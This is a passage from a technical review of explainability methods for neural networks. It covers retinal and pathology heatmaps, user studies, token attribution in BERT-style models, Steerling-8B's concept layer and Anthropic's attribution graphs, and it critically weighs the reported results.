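The strongest agreement with medical experts comes from BagNets trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the small blood vessels of the eye. The disease suits BagNets because its early signs are tiny spots, many of which fit inside a 33-pixel patch. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a "sparse" BagNet to detect it. During training, they added a penalty proportional to the total size of the patch scores, which pushes most scores towards zero and leaves only a few patches with large scores. The network was 90.6% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-50.

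Three ophthalmologists marked every lesion they could find on 65 images. A marked lesion appeared in 96.0% of the patches that the BagNet ranked highest, a larger share than for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation on the ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues chose these two methods for comparison because earlier work had found them good at locating such lesions. Guided Backpropagation had that record even though it failed the 2018 tests with random weights, since a map can match the lesions well simply because they stand out in the picture.

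The 96.0% figure is the share of highlighted patches that contain a lesion, not the share of lesions that the map finds. Djoumessi and colleagues deliberately left out the second measure because a network can diagnose the disease without using every lesion. The ophthalmologists did not fully agree with one another in their annotations, and on an outside dataset the share fell to 66.4%, probably because its annotators had marked only some types of lesion.

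In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*, Ofosu Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026) trained a BagNet on about 800,000 retinal images, mostly without labels, and then adapted it to several diseases. On a set of images with outlined lesions, 67.4% of the BagNet's ten highest-ranked patches contained a lesion. The share was 38.4% for RETFound, a transformer with over 16 times as many parameters, using an LRP-type heatmap. The two systems differ in architecture, training and explanation method, so the gap can't be attributed to the explanation method alone. Neither model was consistently more accurate across the seven disease datasets.

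### Replacing occlusion in prostate pathology

A laboratory in Brno used occlusion to explain a network that finds prostate cancer in tissue slides. A slide can measure more than 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, so the network processes it in small tiles. One occlusion map took 30 to 90 minutes. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster method that pathologists would find equally useful.

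The network suits a comparison of model-inherent and post-hoc maps because it ends by multiplying the highest value in each feature map by a weight and adding up the results. The derivative that HiResCAM uses is zero everywhere except at the highest value, so HiResCAM's scores are the terms of the network's final sum. Krebs and colleagues note that the published guarantee for HiResCAM doesn't directly cover this design, but the scores still add up exactly to the output, apart from the constant. CAM instead applies the weight to the whole feature map. If a map has the value 3 on one gland and 2.9 on another, and the weight is 2, HiResCAM gives them 6 and 0, while CAM gives them 6 and 5.8. Only the first gland counted towards the output, but a pathologist would probably want to see both.

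| Method | Minutes for one slide of 1,499 tiles |
|---|---|
| CAM | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2.19 |
| HiResCAM | 2.20 |
| LRP | 2.98 |
| Occlusion | 26.87 |

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists' outlines of the cancer. In a deletion test that filled the removed areas less conspicuously, CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM all did better than occlusion and LRP. CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better than HiResCAM when the test removed larger shares of the image. HiResCAM's maps also resembled occlusion maps, which an earlier study had found to show the patterns pathologists look for.

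One experienced pathologist then reviewed the HiResCAM and CAM maps for 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both picked out the known signs of cancer, and that CAM also showed signs of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to some cancer patterns but produced many more false positives. Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which cut the time for all the slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The exact sum was a good choice here, but the pathologist's comments did not clearly favour it over CAM, and one person's opinion is not enough to decide between them.

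### What happens when people use the maps

A map can match an expert's outline and still not help anyone make a decision. *HIVE* (2021) tested this with 950 people recruited online, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. The studies covered Grad-CAM and BagNet on photographs of birds and on ImageNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on birds only.

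Participants did two tasks. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for several possible classes and picked the class they thought was right. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants tended to trust predictions that came with an explanation even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They also took longer with the prototype networks, averaging 13.6 minutes per study with ProtoPNet and 10.4 with ProtoTree, compared with 6.9 with Grad-CAM and 6.6 with BagNet.

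*HIVE* comes closest to a user study that directly compares model-inherent and post-hoc maps, because it tested BagNet and Grad-CAM on the same tasks and datasets. But each group of participants saw only one method, and the maps explained different networks, so a difference between the groups could come from the networks' behaviour as well as from the maps.

Djoumessi and colleagues ran a smaller study in which six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged whether retinal images showed signs of diabetic retinopathy. They worked under three conditions: without help, with the BagNet's prediction and its confidence, and with up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches as well. Each condition used 60 images, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers picked the images so that the network was wrong on a quarter of them, and warned the doctors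 that some boxes might contain healthy tissue.

They report that the system improved accuracy on mild cases by 17.5% and cut screening time by about 25%. Each condition included 120 judgements of mild cases, so if the 17.5% means percentage points, it corresponds to 21 more correct answers. The gain is encouraging because mild disease is the hardest to see, but the study is small and half the readers had helped develop or test the system.

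The three conditions separate the effect of the boxes from that of the prediction alone. But none of the doctors saw a post-hoc map, so the study can't show whether boxes from Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients would have helped them as much. Testing this would require giving doctors the same network's predictions with either its own map or a post-hoc one, which neither *HIVE* nor the retinal study did.

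## Token attribution in language models

Evidence in a text often has no clear boundary, unlike a lesion that an ophthalmologist can draw a box around. If a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the evidence is the single noun "keys". But if it judges a film review to be positive, the evidence may be spread over the whole review, and two careful readers could mark different words.

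A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly darker, so gradient methods work on embeddings instead. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gradient methods differentiate the logit with respect to those numbers. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. Integrated Gradients follows a path between two embeddings, and most points on that path don't correspond to any word.

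A chatbot chooses a new token at every step, and each choice has its own logit and attribution, whereas a classifier has only one answer to explain. A 200-token answer therefore has 200 attribution maps, and the later maps also cover the words the model has already generated. If a model answers a question with "Paris, France", the attribution for "France" may fall mostly on "Paris". A user who wants to know which part of the question mattered then has to look at the map for "Paris".

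### Deleted words, joined texts and grammar

Deletion tests need little change to work on text. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses two. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when mask tokens replace the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens. Sufficiency is the average fall when only those top-ranked tokens remain. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, and the map ranks "wonderful" first. If masking "wonderful" lowers the probability to 30%, the fall is 60 points. If keeping only "wonderful" raises it to 95%, the fall is −5 points, because the word alone supports the prediction more strongly than the full review does.

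They also adapt the image mosaic to text. They place two texts from different classes, such as a sports report and a technology report, one after the other and measure the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct text. Attention weights score exactly 50%, which is chance level, and attention rollout also scored at chance on image mosaics. Unlike a vision transformer with a sliding window, the model processes both texts at once, so some attribution to the other text may be correct.

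Grammar tests have a clearer answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", only "keys" makes the verb plural, so a good attribution should rank "keys" high. Researchers usually attribute the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". This cancels the contributions of words that raise both logits equally, much as subtracting the average logit removed the bright edges from B-cos image maps. The score is the reciprocal of the rank of "keys", so it is 1 if "keys" comes first and ¼ if it comes fourth.

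This test assumes that the model uses grammar to choose the verb. A model could also get the verb right by memorising the phrase, or by guessing from the nearest noun in a sentence where that works. A faithful map would then score badly, as it can in tests that use outlines drawn around objects.

### ALTI-Logit and DecompX on ordinary models

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), Javier Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 models. The method traces the direct contributions in the residual stream back to input tokens. It agreed with the grammatical evidence about as well as the plain direct sum did, but did better where the evidence was far from the prediction. On subject-verb agreement, it beat every other method on all the models. Tracing should help most when the evidence is far away, because information about a distant noun can reach the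 verb through the positions in between.

They also found that the model was considerably more likely to choose the wrong word when the evidence contributed little. This suggests that the scores reflect something the model uses, although part of the link is arithmetic, because the contributions are part of the logit difference that decides the answer.

The competitors in the earlier evaluations of ALTI-Logit and its components included erasure (the usual name for occlusion on text), the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that ALTI-Logit came out ahead of them. It also sets out what the scores add up to:

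$$\sum_t R_t+\sum_l F_l=\text{logit}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the score of input token $t$, and $F_l$ is what the feed-forward part of layer $l$ adds directly at the position of the prediction. The second sum is not attributed to any input token, so if the feed-forward layers contribute 6 to a logit of 10, the token scores explain only the remaining 4.

Researchers sometimes use two of these methods in the same study. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) studies how language models translate ambiguous pronouns, whose correct translation may depend on an earlier sentence. It measures the percentage of total attribution that falls on the relevant context, using both ALTI-Logit and erasure because explanation methods often disagree.

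Wang and colleagues compared their own method with DecompX, which keeps a separate vector for each input token, so their results are a useful outside test of DecompX. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, to sort news by topic (AG News), classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness and joined-text scores of the six methods on all three tasks. On news topics, for example, its comprehensiveness was 50.0, compared with 35.6 for sampled Shapley values, 19.6 for a version of Integrated Gradients adapted to text, and 11.3 for Input×Gradient.

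On BERT itself, DecompX still did much better than the gradient methods, but its lead over sampled Shapley values nearly disappeared, even when these used only 25 samples. These results are among the best for decomposition on ordinary trained models, and they show a clear advantage over gradients but a less clear one over perturbation.

### Converting BERT into a B-cos model

Wang and colleagues convert a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on a task at the same time. They delete every bias, including those in attention and layer normalisation, and remove the tanh function from the classification head because its effective weight, $\tanh(x)/x$, is numerically unstable near zero. They replace each linear layer with a B-cos layer that starts from the pretrained weights, then train the model on the task for five epochs with binary cross-entropy and $B=1.5$. They can keep GELU, BERT's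 smooth alternative to ReLU, because it multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which counts as another input-dependent weight.

A token's attribution is its embedding multiplied by the network's effective weights. In BERT, the embedding includes a vector for the token's position, so the attributions account for the whole logit, unlike those of a B-cos vision transformer that adds position vectors. But part of a token's attribution may then come from its position.

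Accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. The paper also reports a loss of about one point on hate speech, but its ablation table shows 80.8% for the conventional model and 78.6% for the B-cos model. First training the converted BERT on Wikipedia for 20 epochs raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.8% and the joined-text score from 70% to 77%, but it took about ten times as many training steps.

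The table gives the faithfulness results for BERT. Higher is better throughout.

| Model and attribution | Comprehensiveness: news | Film reviews | Hate speech | Joined texts: news | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional BERT** | | | | | | |
| Input×Gradient | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
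| DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| **B-cos BERT** | | | | | | |
| Input×Gradient | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 | 79.3 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| The network's own sum | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.3 | 77.6 |

The network's own sum scores highest in every column except joined film reviews, where Shapley values on conventional BERT score a point higher. The paper's claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is therefore slightly too strong.

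As with images, much of the improvement comes from the network itself. The B-cos sum scores an average of 14.6 points higher on comprehensiveness than the best post-hoc method on conventional BERT. Applying LIME to B-cos BERT closes about half of that gap on news and more than two thirds on film reviews, but none on hate speech.

Comprehensiveness also partly measures how strongly a network reacts to masking. On film reviews, the score of Input×Gradient rises from 18 on conventional BERT to 62 on B-cos BERT, above every method on the conventional model. But on joined reviews, Input×Gradient stays close to chance. A gain in faithfulness that large would probably appear in both measures. Comparisons within one network are safer, and in those the B-cos sum still leads on all three tasks, by 5 to 15 points.

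An ablation on hate speech data separates the effects of the design choices. The input terms of conventional BERT's sum, without the biases, score 44.9 on comprehensiveness. A converted network with $B=1$ scores 57.2, and adding alignment with $B=1.5$ gains only another 2.5 points. On joined texts, which test whether attributions tell classes apart, the first two score 70.2 and alignment raises this to 77.6. Most of the gain in comprehensiveness therefore comes from removing the biases and retraining, while the gain on joined texts comes from alignment. Binary cross-entropy, which mattered a lot on image mosaics, slightly lowered the joined-text score.

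Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 short texts on a scale from 1 to 5, scoring how easy each explanation was to understand and how much they agreed with it. On both questions, they rated the B-cos explanations significantly higher than explanations of conventional BERT from three post-hoc methods. Neither rating measures faithfulness, although the B-cos explanations had already done well on the automatic tests.

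Converting a model to B-cos can make it more biased. Annotators labelled 49% of the hate-speech test examples containing the word "black" as toxic. Conventional BERT labelled 53% of these examples toxic, while the B-cos versions labelled 57% toxic with $B=1.5$ and 74% with $B=2.5$. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that clear maps make such shortcuts easier to find, but the conversion introduced part of this one.

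All of these models read a whole text and choose a label. The study did not extend the method to models that write.

### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is an eight-billion-parameter model that generates text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how explanations were built into its training. Guide Labs also ran the evaluations below, so they are not independent.

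Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. Before it computes the logits, a concept layer splits the final state $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon .$$

Each $K_i$ is the vector of a named concept, such as "sports", and $k_i$ is its activation, between 0 and 1. Each $U_j$ is the vector of a concept that the model learns without labels, and $u_j$ is its activation. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at one position.

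The logit of token $y$ is the product of $h$ with a fixed vector $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y .$$

If $h=(4,2)$ and $W_y=(2,1)$ for the token "goal", the logit is 10. The concept "sports", with vector $(3,0)$ and activation 0.9, contributes $2.7\times2=5.4$. An unnamed concept with vector $(1,2)$ and activation 0.5 contributes 2. The residual, $(0.8,1)$, contributes the remaining 2.6.

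Any set of concept vectors gives an exact sum, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. If the vector for "sports" were $(0,3)$ instead, its contribution would be 2.7, the residual's would be 5.3, and the total would still be 10. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact decomposition is uninformative when the residual accounts for most of the total. During training, they randomly drop the residual and penalise what the unnamed concepts fail to reconstruct.

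They measure the concepts' share of the total size of the logit's three parts. In the example, it is $(5.4+2)/10=74\%$. For Steerling-8B, it was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% afterwards. This share includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction the named ones explain. Removing the residual would have made the share 100%, as in FaCT, where the classifier receives only what the dictionary rebuilds. They kept the residual because removing it in a smaller trial reduced capability too much.

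The concept layer also explains only the last step, from the final state to the logit. A class activation map has the same limit, but it uses grid positions instead of concepts. For example, the concept layer shows that "sports" raised the logit of "goal", but not which words in the prompt activated "sports".

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define a model as inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things:

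- **Nativeness:** the variables that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts how the logit will change after an intervention, to within a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

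The definition applies to one kind of attribution and one kind of intervention at a time. It does not require people to understand the whole model, and someone has to choose the tolerance and the fraction. But it makes the claim testable and separates problems that tend to be grouped under the word "faithful". Gradients can fail on agreement because they predict only the effects of tiny changes, and occlusion can fail on validity because the model was not trained on inputs like the altered one.

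For the concept layer, nativeness and agreement follow from the formula. If an experimenter halves the activation of "sports" and leaves the residual alone, the logit of "goal" falls by exactly 2.7. If the software recomputed the residual after the change, the new residual would cancel the change. The agreement therefore applies to an edit at the very end of the network.

Edits to earlier layers are less predictable. Guide Labs can steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in these layers, but after the main training run, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a validity problem, since the model had not been trained with such additions. After they added short phases of training with steering, a language model judge scored the target concept's presence at 1.25 out of 2, up from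 1.07. Text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, still well below the 1.59 that the earlier version reached when the researchers named the concept in the prompt.

### Masks that the model knows from training

For input tokens, Madsen and colleagues start from occlusion, with a mask token as the baseline value. In most language models, this would put the input out of distribution. But a diffusion model is trained entirely to fill in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat a mask as a position whose token is unknown.

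Hesse and colleagues adapted image classifiers to missing patches, and Bhalla and colleagues tuned classifiers on masked images. Steerling-8B instead learns to handle masked inputs from the start. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs also masked tokens in the user's messages to keep the model accustomed to masks in prompts, even though it is trained to predict only the answer.

Token attribution in Steerling-8B is therefore a perturbation method that training has made more trustworthy, rather than a sum read from inside the model. The software computes the scores with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, using the mask token's embedding as the reference, so the families of methods overlap further in practice. If only one token moves from mask to word while the others stay fixed, the integral equals the drop that occlusion measures, which two forward passes would give directly. If all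 the tokens move together, the scores add up to the difference in output between the actual prompt and a fully masked one. The published formula is consistent with both procedures.

Only the two ends of the path between mask and word stay within what the model saw in training, although Madsen and colleagues say the whole path does. Masking as they describe it replaces whole tokens, so the model would not have seen a blend of 40% mask and 60% "Paris", which is not a token.

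Redundant evidence is still a problem when the model is given a mask it saw in training. If a prompt mentions both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower", masking either one may change the output little. A diffusion model is especially good at guessing a masked word from its neighbours, so the score measures what a word adds beyond what the rest of the prompt already suggests.

Too much masking lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the main training run, the score fell by about a quarter from its peak as the share of masked tokens gradually rose towards 80%. In a later comparison from the same checkpoint, training with a uniform mix of masking levels raised the score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while with continued heavy masking it fell to 28.0%.

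All four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracks concern the concept layer. Guide Labs supports its token scores with the argument about masks, not with a comparison with LIME or DecompX like the one Wang and colleagues made.

### Correct numbers with the wrong label

Naming concepts requires training data labeled with the concepts that occur in each passage. Guide Labs had a language model write free-form tags for 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller program to label the whole corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Each label applies to a passage of perhaps 150 tokens, so Steerling-8B has to learn which tokens in it express the concept.

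In a study of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most strongly associated with each concept, and considered 55% of the lists recognisable and 17% incoherent. In a second round, they rated how well various names fitted 34 concepts. The program's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, other people's names 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72, so the program's names usually suit the texts they came from. To test separately whether the names suit the variables inside Steerling-8B, a language model compared each name with the tokens that the concept's vector raises most, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

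Concept leakage occurs when a variable encodes information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Suppose this variable is more active in passages about men and contributes 3 to the logit of "he". That contribution is exact, and lowering the activation would have exactly the predicted effect. The explanation therefore satisfies the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth because a reader would conclude that the topic of sport led to "he", when the hidden information about gender did.

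Ordinary training encourages leakage, because a variable that carries extra useful information lowers the loss. As a partial remedy, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own activations with the true labels during the main run, so that later computation couldn't rely on the extra information. It phased this out afterwards because no labels exist when the model is in use.

Overlap between named and unnamed concepts causes a related problem. If an unnamed concept also encodes sport, the credit for sport is split between it and the named concept, whose share then looks too small. The measure of overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, so named and unnamed concepts are least cleanly separated in the instruction-tuned model, the version people talk to.

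### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size from 2023 to early 2025. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

| Average benchmark score (%) | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
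| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive for its training budget, which is fair before instruction tuning, but afterwards it scores about 20 points below the three strongest models. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, so the diffusion design alone can't explain the gap. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer and how much from less training.

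Guide Labs got better evidence of the concept layer's effect on loss by training smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. The fitted curves suggest that the layer raises loss slightly and that this increase does not grow with scale. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks, from 89% in a model of ten million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. The fits have wide margins of error, partly because the layer makes up most of the smallest models. Still, they predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72.

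### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the computation of an already trained language model through a substitute model. The substitute replaces the original's feed-forward layers with a large dictionary of features, trained to reproduce those layers' outputs with only a few features active at a time. For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the input tokens. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

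In one of their examples, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which lead, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A map over the input tokens could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital", but it would not have shown the step through Texas.

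The substitute is imperfect, so the method adds an error term for the difference between each feed-forward layer's output and what the features give. If a layer outputs 5 and the features give 4, the error term is 1. With these terms, the substitute matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because a residual guarantees it, as in Steerling-8B. An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so the method can't explain whatever passes through it. Like the direct sum, the method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain how they were computed.

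Anthropic's researchers reported that the substitute without the error terms predicted the same next token as the original model in only about half of cases. They also reported getting satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a favourable selection. Interventions like the one with California are stronger evidence than the graph alone, because they test the original model.

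It is also uncertain whether the features are the right units. In a 2026 study cited by Madsen and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues examined sparse autoencoders, a closely related kind of dictionary. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and partly random ones did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests that edit the model's behaviour. The result may not apply to the dictionaries behind attribution graphs, but it is a reason to compare those with random ones too.
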